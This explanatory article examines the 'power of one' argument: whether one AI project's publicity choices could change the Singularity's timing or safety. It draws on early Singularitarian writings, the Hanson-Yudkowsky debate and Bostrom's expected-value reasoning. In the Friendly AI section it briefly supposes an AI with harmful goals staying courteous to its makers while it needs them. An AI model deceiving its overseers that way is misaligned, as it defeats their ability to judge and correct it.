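# The "power of one" argument: can one AI project's handling of publicity change when the Singularity comes and whether it is safe?

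## What the argument claims

According to the "power of one" argument, if a single early artificial intelligence (AI) project suddenly attracts public attention, its response has a small but real chance of changing when machines surpass human intelligence and whether those machines are safe for people. The label has no known author, but many of the ideas behind it took shape on internet mailing lists in the 1990s and early 2000s, among people who expected superhuman AI within their own lifetimes and wanted to help bring it about.

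The argument concerns small, little-known projects that become widely known within days or weeks. A recent case is OpenClaw, an AI agent that users install on their own computers. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, describes how this work by a single developer, Peter Steinberger, spread remarkably fast and gave rise to Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents. Some press reports compared Moltbook to the arrival of superhuman AI. *Agents Unleashed*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects that comparison as far from true, but adds that a developer never knows which open-source project might take off.

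### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A project that few people know may suddenly become well known.
2. Its response (what it publishes, whose money it takes, what it tells reporters and officials) affects its funds and recruits, and also the behaviour of rivals and regulators.
3. Funds, recruits, rivals and regulators affect when advanced AI arrives and how safely people build it.
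4. So much depends on the date and the safety of advanced AI that even a small chance of affecting either one matters a great deal.

The practical conclusion is that a project in this position should treat its handling of publicity as a decision that could affect everyone, and prepare for it. The four premises do not determine which response is right. A project that accepts them all could decide to recruit as fast as it can or to stop giving interviews.

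Premise 1 is easy to grant. Sudden fame is rare for any given project, but OpenClaw shows that one programmer's work can be enough to bring it. Premise 2 is also modest. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) named publicity and private conversation as the two ways for a nonprofit to reach individual donors, and he hoped that politicians would not interfere. Premise 3 is much harder to establish. A rival may copy a famous project's design and still finish its own system when it would have anyway, and a regulator may hold hearings that lead to no rule.

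The relevant measure of success is therefore counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a project acts and what would have happened without it. Suppose a newly famous project publishes a method that shortens the time needed to build advanced AI by a year, but a competitor would have published the same method two months later. The project's counterfactual impact on the date is then about two months at most, even if newspapers credit it with the full year.

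Premise 4 relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so accepting it does not require believing that a project will probably succeed. Paul Crowley, commenting on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), wrote that a donor need not be confident that a gift will reduce the risk of catastrophe, as long as the expected reduction is not negligible. Another commenter, Jonah S., agreed but cautioned that in practice one has to take special care to check that an organisation is making a positive difference at all. This caution applies to every later step of the argument. Yudkowsky (2001) had reasoned as Crowley did in an earlier message to the journalist Declan McCullagh, saying that he did not necessarily forecast a large probability of success and had picked the actions that led to the "greatest available probability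 of success".

### The main terms

In this argument, the Singularity means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that people expect to follow it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term widely known with a 1993 essay that compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. In a debate on the Extropians email list, preserved in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced the idea to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than any past advance.

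The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to organise the debate around Vinge's concept, complained that "Singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. It left out Vinge's opinions on how soon this would happen and how fast change would then be. His complaint matters for the power of one argument because timing is one of the two things the argument claims a project can change.

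The term "Singularity" is still vague, and Fortune (2026) contrasts two current uses. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, means a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. If Altman is right, there may be no single day for a project to hasten or delay, and a claim about the date has to be restated as a claim about the pace of change.

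Partly for such reasons, many researchers now prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by effects, so it covers gradual as well as sudden change and does not require a machine that outdoes people at everything. On his personal website, Yudkowsky advises readers to forget the older word, which he says had a much narrower meaning when he started and has since picked up unsavoury connotations.

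A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and can improve its own design. The idea behind it comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and that the process could continue until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. The power of one argument relies heavily, though implicitly, on seed AI. If the first program can be modest and can do most of the later improvement itself, a handful of people might write it, and a few extra recruits or a single donation could decide whether they finish.

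In a forum thread, one participant criticised the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, for giving too much weight to the chance that a few people might have an insight and invent general AI "in a basement". The participant thought the task was more like colonising Mars than solving an open problem in mathematics. Jacob Cannell strongly agreed, then softened his agreement a little and placed the task on a spectrum between the two. The closer the task is to colonising Mars, the less one small project can do, whether or not it is famous.

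Friendly AI is an older term for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* reconstructs the reasoning that made the term seem necessary. Within the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than people. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that ranks possible states of the world, and will try to bring about the highest-ranked ones. People will be unable to stop it, so the outcome depends on whether the function is reasonably in harmony with what humans want. If it is, the AI is Friendly and improves the world by human standards; otherwise it essentially wipes humanity out, or does worse. On this account, friendliness has little to do with a pleasant manner, since an AI with harmful goals could still be courteous to its makers while it needed them.

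### A shift in the date and a shift in safety

The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The date claim is that a project's response to publicity may hasten or delay the Singularity. The safety claim is that the response may make Friendly AI more or less likely. Vinge had already separated the two questions in his essay. He asked first whether people could avoid such progress and then, if they could not, whether they could guide events to survive.

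A little notation makes the independence plain. Let *A* and *B* be two responses open to a project (say, publishing its code or withholding it), let *T* be the date of the Singularity and let *F* be the outcome in which the resulting AI is friendly. The two claims are then:

- Date claim: E(*T* | *A*) ≠ E(*T* | *B*), so that the expected date differs between the responses.
- Safety claim: P(*F* | *A*) ≠ P(*F* | *B*), so that the probability of friendliness differs between them.

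Neither inequality implies the other. If a newly famous project released a tool that sped up experiments at every laboratory, careful and careless alike, the Singularity might come a year earlier without any change in the odds of friendliness. If the project instead used its fame to persuade the leading laboratories to adopt a safety test that takes one night to run, the odds would improve and the date would hardly move.

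Publicity can also make the Singularity less safe without changing when it comes. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post also by Jonah S., says that listeners who find an advocate's claims unbelievable tend to think less of the cause as well as the advocate, especially when the advocate appears to be seeking attention or status. One careless spokesman could therefore make concern about AI risk less respectable among the people whose help the cause needs.

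In 1999, Yudkowsky held the date claim almost without the safety claim. He argued in a mailing-list message that people had a better chance of getting whatever they wanted if they built a superhuman AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". His main reasons were that AI would be feasible well before the rival routes to superhuman intelligence, and that delay would greatly raise the probability of a catastrophic war. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would also be a super-ethical one. If that had been true in a sense that favoured people, the safety claim would have been empty, because no project's choices could have made the outcome bad. He added that the invention of Friendly AI had complicated matters.

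The safety claim also requires that the character of the first system have a lasting effect on what comes after. Another message by Yudkowsky from the 1999 discussion raised the possibility that much later superintelligences are "sensitive to the initial conditions". If they are not, the care or carelessness of the first designers eventually stops mattering, at least for anyone who survives the early stages. On his later website, Yudkowsky leans toward the view that initial conditions do matter, writing that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. He also calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so anyone who quotes the early documents to support the power of one argument is quoting positions that their author has dropped.

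The claims about timing and safety are independent, but they can still interact. An earlier Singularity leaves less time for research on friendliness, which is a reason to want it later. The early Singularitarians mostly wanted it sooner, because they feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) would destroy humanity first. Some also thought that the date mattered even apart from the risks. When Samantha Atkins suggested that humanity might be better off if the full Singularity did not come within a decade or two, Brian Atkins (2001), a director of the Singularity Institute, replied that 150,000 people were dying every day and told her to multiply that by the ten years she wished for, which gives about 550 million deaths. His argument assumes that the Singularity would put an end to death. An unfriendly AI would not save these lives, so even this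 argument for speed requires answering the safety question first.

### The early singularitarian setting

This way of thinking began in a very small circle, on the email list of the Extropy Institute, an organisation for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. One of the Institute's founders recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money started it, and that in the early 1990s the list was already discussing many ideas that readers today consider prophetic. A second list, SL4, split off for people who took the most startling ideas about the future for granted. Yudkowsky's *Principles* defined a Singularitarian as anyone who thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and worked towards it. It traced the movement's outlook to the Extropians' individualism and distrust of authority. Its principle of independence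 held that if every other Singularitarian died in an accident, the last one would carry on alone.

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. By April 2001, a mailing-list message by Arctic Fox (2001) was pointing a reader to recent SL4 discussions of the public reaction to the Singularity and of how the Institute should handle the media. The Institute was small. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), sought major donors to match gifts of up to $10,000, all of it for a subsistence salary so that Yudkowsky could keep working on the theory of Friendly AI. The first donor had pledged $2,000. A reader's comment under *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lamented that the Institute had one research fellow and was looking for one more, while most of the world was unaware of AI altogether. With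 only one research fellow, the Institute would have doubled its research staff if a single newspaper article had brought in one capable recruit.

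## The case that one project's choices can matter

Before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky hoped that an article in the right magazine would bring in its first recruits. *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000, sets out how a small group could use public attention to bring superhuman AI closer. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning a plan for changing the future rather than a prediction of it.

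In an appendix, Yudkowsky estimated when several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. His middle estimate was 2010 or a little earlier for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology to kill most of humanity, and perhaps all of it, so he thought AI had to come first. His target was 2010, preferably 2005, which meant making the Singularity happen ten to fifteen years earlier. Neither the weapons nor the AI arrived on this schedule. The document is still worth studying because he wrote down the steps by which he expected publicity to help bring the Singularity sooner.

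### The publicity plan

Yudkowsky wanted publicity to win supporters without making enemies. At the time no organised group opposed the Singularity, and he hoped to keep it that way. But an article exciting enough to recruit a programmer may also alarm a senator. He would have liked rich people in Silicon Valley and open-source programmers (who write software that anyone may copy and alter) to believe in the project while politicians, television producers and opponents of technology worried about something else. He thought this was probably impossible, because if his side did not spread the idea, someone else would.

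That admission limits the impact any project can claim, because a project gets no credit for the public hearing of the idea if others would have spread it anyway. A project can still influence which version people hear first and whether anyone is ready to answer the worst versions. Yudkowsky therefore advised spreading favourable ideas before hostile ones, or at least having replies that would spread faster than the hostile ones.

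He began with a narrow audience of possible founders, funders, writers and exceptionally able programmers, whom he hoped to reach through outlets such as the technology news site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He assumed that at least 1,000 people must actually read an article to produce one useful recruit, though readers already comfortable with radical technology might produce recruits at about ten times that rate. These were order-of-magnitude guesses from his experience with one of his own websites, but they explain why he thought articles were worth the trouble. At the basic rate, an article with 20,000 readers would produce about 20 helpers for an Institute that he expected to open with one or two full-time developers.

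Later he hoped to win over Silicon Valley as a whole, through magazines such as *Wired* and well-known spokesmen. In earlier drafts he had proposed approaching prominent people directly, but he dropped the idea because most of those he wanted had stopped taking calls from strangers. They would have to read about the Singularity and get in touch themselves, so the plan had to start with a published article.

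Yudkowsky advised approaching the general public last, and only when necessary or when the Institute had the resources to handle a "public flap". Waiting until a controversy had started would let opponents speak first. But he thought that if the project could finish without becoming a political issue, perhaps it should.

The plan also called for different texts for different audiences. First-step documents, such as magazine articles, television interviews and web pages that outside sites link to, reach people who have never heard of the Singularity. Second-step documents are the websites mentioned in first-step material, and their readers were interested or horrified enough to look further. Everything else on the subject, including the plan itself, is a third-step document. The most startling claims belong in the later steps. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics*, summarized the advice in ten mock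 commandments, one of which told writers to let an audience feel the shock of the future without sending it "screaming into the night".

Holding things back in this way raises a question of honesty, which Yudkowsky answered with a rule he named "invariance under the whole story". A short account may leave out facts and understate the scale of what is coming, but its reasoning and emotional appeal must still hold when the reader learns the rest. The writer may not assert anything he does not believe, and a reader who goes on to the full account should not feel that the first one was a lie. Yudkowsky's example of a text that would fail described a group of enhanced humans who stay on a human scale and help with scientific advances. He did not believe in that future, and readers would have found this out when they reached his plans to take the world apart molecule by molecule.

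The rule forbids false pictures but allows much vagueness. Yudkowsky recommended saying little about the form that superhuman help would take, so that readers could imagine whatever they found bearable. He expected readers who later learned more to blame their own imaginations. But they might just as easily blame the author, and a project that became famous while following this rule could still be accused of hiding its real aims. He also advised presenting the benefits before the risks, though he considered it unethical to use a reader's enthusiasm to argue that there were no risks.

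Reporters complicate the scheme because they can read every layer and quote from any of them. Yudkowsky warned that people quote the exciting last paragraph of a careful argument, and said he had learned this from a bad experience with a friendly author. First-step documents therefore had to be simple enough to still make sense when retold by someone who remembered only the highlights, and in the wrong order. His only defences against a sensationalist journalist were to establish the Institute first and to ask better journalists to respond.

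He soon declared much of the plan obsolete. In a note added after the Institute's founding, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The Institute now planned to have a private research team design its AI instead of developing it as open-source software. This change strengthened the case that a single project could settle the matter, but it weakened the case that publicity matters, because a private team has less need of the many volunteers that publicity might attract. Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from those years and reversed his view that sooner is better. Even the original document left some doubt about what intervention could do. It includes a formula for comparing actions by how far they shift the probabilities of different futures, but also a maxim, Clemmensen's Law, which says that ordinary changes hardly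 affect the date.

### From attention to outcome

Publicity can speed up a project most directly by bringing in money and staff. A wealthy reader sees an article and donates, the organisation hires people, and the work finishes sooner. In the plan, Yudkowsky expected different levels of funding to support quite different organisations.

| Funds | What they would support |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Registration as a charity, with no paid staff |
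| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two software projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, a paid recruiter of volunteers and corporate users, and one or two people writing about the Singularity |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The final AI project, supporting research and publicity on a large scale |

He thought the Institute might beat nanotechnology only at the highest level. He believed that organisations usually move from one level to the next by chance, when a donor turns up, and that if the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen walked in with ten million dollars, the Institute should skip the stages in between. On this view, a few weeks of fame could matter more than years of steady work if the right donor was reading.

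The source of the money can matter as much as the amount. The Institute could spend an individual's gift wherever it was needed most, whereas a foundation's grant usually came tied to a particular project. Venture capitalists would probably insist on keeping the code private, and Yudkowsky thought that one developer and a thousand volunteers would be better than ten paid developers.

He worried most about funders who joined the board because the Singularity sounded cool. When a working seed AI was almost ready to run, they might lose their nerve and start meddling in its design. He wanted the engineers to be free to leave and take the code with them. Someone more concerned about safety than he was at the time might welcome a board that hesitated before switching on a superhuman machine. Either way, whom a project lets in during its first weeks of fame could determine who can stop it years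 later, so publicity could affect the Singularity's safety as well as its date.

A project's publicity can also influence its rivals. Competitors learn from the coverage that an approach works, and often something about how. They may then copy the approach, improve on it or hurry to overtake it. Yudkowsky had put off publishing the design of Flare, a programming language he was planning, partly because he feared that others would release crippled versions. He also thought delay was dangerous, since a bad design could take over the market before the Institute published a good one. Competitors can copy a famous project's safety practices or its neglect of safety. The plan gives no evidence that competitors would have acted differently without the publicity.

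Publicity takes more steps to have an effect through regulation. It must alarm the public or officials, legislators must respond, and the new rules must slow the work or change how people do it. Yudkowsky thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He considered limits on government funding and mandatory public disclosure more likely. He suggested preparing for the worst case by storing copies of the project's materials abroad, so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

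Yudkowsky feared opposition, and he changed the project's technical design to avoid publicity before the project had received any. An earlier version of the plan would have run the final program over the internet, on many separate computers. He abandoned this idea and gave the probability of public or governmental opposition as a primary reason.

A commenter later sketched a way in which regulation might affect safety, in response to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (Salamon, 2010), an appeal for volunteers published on the Institute's behalf. The commenter wrote that the Institute's warnings might lead to rules that prevented early AI accidents, and that people might then grow complacent and allow a much larger one. If the Institute had never existed, an early disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might have prompted governments to regulate AI effectively. The commenter invented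 this scenario and gave no reason to think it likely, but it illustrates how many things must go as expected for a warning to make a technology safer.

Publicity may also shape what people first associate with an idea. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes conversations with machine-learning researchers, many of whom did not know that anyone was working to reduce the risks of superintelligence. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and of everything the researcher associated with him, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. As an example, the researcher cited *So you want to be a seed AI programmer*, Yudkowsky's text about who should work on a seed AI project, and said that a crank had clearly written it. The blogger admits that he or she also mistook the text for a parody at first.

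The layered documents were meant to prevent this accident, in which a text for a handful of prospective programmers reached a professional whose respect could have helped the cause. However, this is only one person's reaction, and the researchers who had heard nothing had no bad impression to overcome. Putting people off in this way would also harm safety only if they would otherwise have done useful work on the problem.

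### Why a small push might go far

Defenders of the argument have answered the objection that influence could easily fade over so many steps, first by saying that the field is tiny. Salamon told prospective fellows that the set of people trying to avert human extinction from AI was "frighteningly small", and that this made it "plausible that you can tip the balance". She was offering visits of between a week and three months. If a few weeks of a volunteer's time could tip the balance, a burst of fame that brought in several full-time researchers surely could too.

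Sound reasoning supports this. The first people to work on a neglected problem can take the easiest and most important tasks, and one newcomer adds a tenth to a field of ten but almost nothing to a field of ten thousand. But a large share of the effort may still be a small share of what the problem requires. If making AI safe takes a thousand researchers, an eleventh would be welcome but would not change the outcome. A small contribution can decide the outcome only when success and failure are already closely balanced, and Salamon's appeal gives no reason to believe that they are.

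One commenter asked for a defence of the claim that the Institute could be confident of improving the future, and of doing more good than the same money could do in the present. The respondent conceded that nobody could guarantee success and that the Institute's work was not sufficient for a good outcome. But the respondent argued that unless someone took responsibility, a good outcome would be pure luck, and that nobody else came close to taking it. The commenter read further and withdrew some objections, but was still unconvinced. The reply gives a reason for somebody to do the work, but doesn't show whether one more person or article would change the result.

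Early choices may also become almost impossible to undo, even if it would have been easy to choose differently at the start. Jedlička (2026) applies this idea to AI in *Why do we need social singularity*. Past decisions narrow present ones, often because people have coordinated around a choice or sunk money into it, not because it is technically better, and quite a small event can set the direction. His example is the width of railway track. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over rival gauges in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the spread of the same gauge, which replaced more than twenty incompatible ones.

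Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance decisions in AI that leave lasting traces in later systems. A developer chooses which data to train on, which rules the model should follow, and whether to let anyone download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and these choices may affect successor systems. Elon Musk and his company xAI publicly described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and Jedlička suggests that this stance may also influence how the company trains and moderates its later models.

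These cases are good evidence that choices can last, but much weaker evidence that a small project can make such choices. Parliament decided the British gauge, and a war helped to decide the American one. Large, rich developers such as OpenAI and Meta made most of the AI decisions that Jedlička lists. A little-known project would have comparable power only if its methods spread widely while people were still free to choose. The argument is most persuasive when a project suddenly becomes famous in a new area, because that is when its methods are most likely to spread in this way.

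The boldest assumption behind the argument is that the first project to succeed decides the outcome for everyone. If so, the last few recruits or donations could settle the future by determining who finishes first. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange from late 2008 on whether AI could improve itself fast enough for this to happen. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that builds tools for building better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson observed that even a tiny chance of such a prize might attract an investor, but he asked what would convince anyone that the chance was even that large.

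Hanson then turned to the real person he thought had come closest. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he led a skilled team that tried to build them. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with video conferencing and linked text like that on the web. By Hanson's account the demonstration wowed the computer world, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without dominating anything. Hanson thought the team failed because a few key insights are not enough, and most tools also need thousands of small ones that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. The story is discouraging about publicity too, since the demonstration's success did not keep the project funded.

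Yudkowsky replied that AI differs in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. Better software helps an engineer a little in designing the next version, but an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer. He thought recursivity and the way early advantages accumulate explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant and did not see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

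They agreed that the winner of such a contest pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins help produce later ones. The lead is smaller when competitors share standards and when information about one team's work leaks to the others. Hanson noted that farming and industry had much less lopsided results than the origin of life, where the one surviving form seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

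Publicity creates a problem for the power of one argument because it leaks information about the project. A famous project attracts rivals who study it, reporters who describe its methods and job offers for its staff. A defender of the argument may say that one project matters because others will imitate it, or because it could finish first and decide the outcome alone. These defenses tend to conflict, because the more others imitate a project, the less likely it is to keep its lead.

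### Whether attention changes behaviour

Any argument that publicity can change the outcome assumes that people will act on what they learn. In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, Yudkowsky cast doubt on a common version of this assumption. Forecasters often say that after some event W, everyone will see that X is true, adopt goal Y and support policy Z. One of his examples, from his own field, was the forecast that as AI becomes more sophisticated, everyone will realise that real AI is on the way and start to take Friendly AI seriously.

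Yudkowsky expected something much duller. Most people would be unable to tell the newest breakthrough from Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess or IBM's Watson winning a quiz show. The same small group would worry about Friendly AI as before. A few more relatively young scientists would accept X, and people in power would use W to argue for policies that already had backing. He compared this with recent monetary policy. Some commentators had predicted hyperinflation after the US Federal Reserve created large amounts of money. Inflation came in below trend, but members of Congress kept worrying about it.

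Readers offered counterexamples. One pointed out that people did believe in powered aircraft after the Wright brothers' first short flight, and that astronauts stood on the Moon twelve years after the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Governments built new military doctrines around the tanks of the First World War even though the tanks were slow and kept breaking down. Another reader objected that events like these come to mind partly because they made news. Few people noticed the invention of the needle that doctors used for smallpox vaccination, though it turned out to be very important.

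Another critic thought that Yudkowsky was focused on the wrong audience. This critic argued that informed people had foreseen every big economic effect of a new technology at least a few years ahead, so researchers and other elites would probably see human-level AI coming and try in good faith to deal with it. The critic did allow a 10 per cent chance that AI would develop surprisingly fast. If elites do respond, which would be encouraging for humanity, the outcome depends less on any single project and more on how well society handles a problem it has recognised.

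Yudkowsky argues against a stronger claim than the "power of one" argument needs. Recruitment works if one reader in a thousand responds, and he granted that a few young scientists would change their minds. Regulation requires a response from officials or large numbers of voters, so his pessimism is a stronger objection there. If the public forgets within a week, a project's careless remarks in an interview also do little lasting harm.

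Yudkowsky's forecast that the public would not notice AI has held up poorly. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI. Yudkowsky was more accurate about how people would respond to the news. Much of the resistance Jedlička describes concerns jobs and working conditions, grievances that unions and political allies have long supported, although the list also includes warnings about existential risk.

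Jedlička makes the most ambitious claim for the power of attention, that society's response to the expected technological singularity may delay or prevent it. He distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in AI itself, from what he calls the social singularity, a break in society caused by expecting that threshold. The social singularity occurs once responses to the expected arrival of AI are strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern the technology, so it can come before the technological one.

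When depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that people will likewise respond to AI as they understand it, and that their beliefs can draw them into organised groups. He imagines one bloc of workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI, and another of people who have lost work or independence to it. Their conflict could speed up AI development, restrain it or stop it. Predicting a singularity might even prevent it, if the prediction led enough people to mobilise against it.

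This theoretical paper criticizes scenarios in which people lose power to AI gradually and without much resistance. Jedlička presents his historical cases as aids to thought and does not claim that they will repeat. He leaves the question of when a given mechanism becomes decisive to later research, and he judges present protests too small to halt the spread of AI. The paper makes a reasonable case that expectations could change the course of the technology, but the cause it describes is a whole society's reaction.

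On this account, a single project would matter only if it set off or shaped such a reaction. Jedlička cites research on thresholds in collective behaviour, where a few people's decision to join can bring in many more, to explain why even the participants in a revolution often fail to see it coming. Close to such a threshold, one project's announcement or one badly handled interview might start a movement. At other times the same interview would get only brief news coverage, and the project could not reliably predict which would happen.

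## How a small probability becomes a large stake

An appendix to *The Plan to Singularity* contains the arithmetic behind the power of one argument. In it Yudkowsky described an art of altering the future, which he named navigation. A navigator lists the possible futures, gives each one a value, and estimates how likely each would be after every available action. The value of an action *A* is its expected value:

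V(*A*) = the sum, over all futures *F*, of P(*F* | *A*) × V(*F*)

The navigator takes the action with the highest total. If two actions leave some future equally likely, that future adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot affect the choice. The choice depends on the probability shift (the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome), weighted by the difference in value between the futures involved.

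### Trading war against Singularity

The appendix gives an example with two actions. Action 1 leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Action 2 leads to war with 20 per cent and to the Singularity with 45 per cent. Yudkowsky put no values on these outcomes. Let the Singularity be worth *S* and war −*N*, and let everything else count as zero. Then:

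- V(action 1) = 0.50*S* − 0.30*N*
- V(action 2) = 0.45*S* − 0.20*N*

Action 2 lowers the chance of the Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of war by ten, so it is better exactly when *N* is greater than *S*/2. Anyone who thinks the war would be as bad as the Singularity would be good should therefore choose action 2.

Counting everything else as zero hides an assumption about the remaining futures, which have a probability of 20 per cent under action 1 and 35 per cent under action 2. Yudkowsky did not expect these futures to last, because he thought life as we know it would end when people either destroyed themselves or invented better minds. Suppose he was right, and a fraction *q* of the undecided futures eventually reach the Singularity while the rest end in war. The total probability of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20*q* under action 1 and 0.45 + 0.35*q* under action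 2, so action 2 is better only if *q* is more than one third. Provided the Singularity is better than war, the exact values of *S* and *N* no longer matter, and the choice depends on what people would do with the extra time.

The appendix also gives an example of how a navigator can pursue the wrong shift. Some people would prefer to reach the Singularity through uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, and might consider sabotaging AI projects to bring this about. Yudkowsky answered that such infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely. The difference in value between two good futures is small compared with the difference between either of them and extinction. A famous project that uses its interviews to attack a slightly less careful rival could make the same mistake.

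### A chain for one publicity decision

Nobody can look up how much an interview or a donation shifts the probability, so the usual approach is to break the effect into steps, estimate each one, and multiply the estimates. The table below uses invented numbers that no study supports.

| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A little-known project suddenly becomes famous | 1 in 10 |
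| Difference | Its response differs from what it would have done by default | 1 in 5 |
| Persistence | The difference still affects AI development when it matters | 1 in 20 |
| Decisiveness | The difference turns a bad outcome into a good one | 1 in 1,000 |

These probabilities multiply to one in a million. Each one assumes that the earlier links have held, and the last must be net of the chance that the response turns a good outcome into a bad one. A project that is already famous can drop the first link, which raises the total to one in 100,000.

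If a good outcome saves the roughly eight billion people now alive, raising its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose the careful response costs the project $5 million, perhaps because the project turns away a donor who wants control, and a health charity could have used that money to save 1,000 people at $5,000 each. The careful response then saves eight times as many lives in expectation. This assumes that the chance of persistence is 1 in 20. Few programmers could say whether 1 in 20 or 1 in 200 is closer to the truth, and at 1 in 200 the expected benefit falls to 800 lives, fewer than the charity would save.

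Errors in the same direction also compound. If all four estimates are three times too high, their product is 81 times too high. The physicist Michael Nielsen multiplied ranges for a similar problem in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He thought a reasonable person could give human-level AI within 100 years a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. He gave the same range to rapid self-improvement after that, and 0.2 to 0.9 to a complete transformation of the world as a result. The resulting probability of the Singularity ran from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent, with about 1 to 50 per cent for people of moderate views. If each estimate in the publicity chain could be three times too high or too low, the product runs from about one in 81 million to one in 12,000.

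A reader of Nielsen's blog objected that the answer depends on how many steps are listed. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two makes no difference, because the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the whole. The reader accepted the mathematics but thought that people would give every new step, even a minor one, the same cautious range and so lower the total. This is a real danger for the publicity chain. A sceptic could divide "persistence" into ten stages, give each a 50% chance and get a total of about one in a thousand, while an enthusiast could merge it into the next step and overlook its uncertainty.

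### A later date against a safer outcome

The chain above ends in a shift in safety, so a shift in the date needs its own value. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known way to compare the two. Its opening estimates seem to favor speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

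Bostrom then argued that this reasoning supports putting safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could delay settlement by years or perhaps decades, and a civilisation that destroys itself loses the whole future. He estimated that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years at a steady value, one per cent of it is 10 million years. More generally, the longest delay worth accepting is the reduction in risk multiplied by the length of the future.

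At this exchange rate, the illustrative shift of one in a million justifies a delay of 1,000 years, and one in a billion justifies a delay of one year. A project that accepted Bostrom's premises could almost ignore the date except where it affected safety, as it did in the plan. Yudkowsky at first put a 65 per cent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2007 and 2015, or about eight percentage points a year. Bringing AI forward by one year within that period would have cut the chance that nanotechnology came first by about eight points. On Bostrom's scale this is worth some 80 million years of delay, so even a small acceleration would have looked extremely valuable, though the calculation depended on the accuracy of Yudkowsky's forecast.

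Bostrom's exchange rate holds only for people who regard the absence of future lives as a loss. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, nobody is harmed if other galaxies stay empty. Speed becomes important again, because people now alive may die before the benefits arrive. Brian Atkins made the same point when he counted the deaths that each day of delay would cause. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

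More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumed that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by holding their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one third. When he allowed safety to improve with time, the best delay was usually under ten years. Very fast progress in safety favoured an earlier launch because the risk soon falls, and so did very slow progress, because waiting achieves little.

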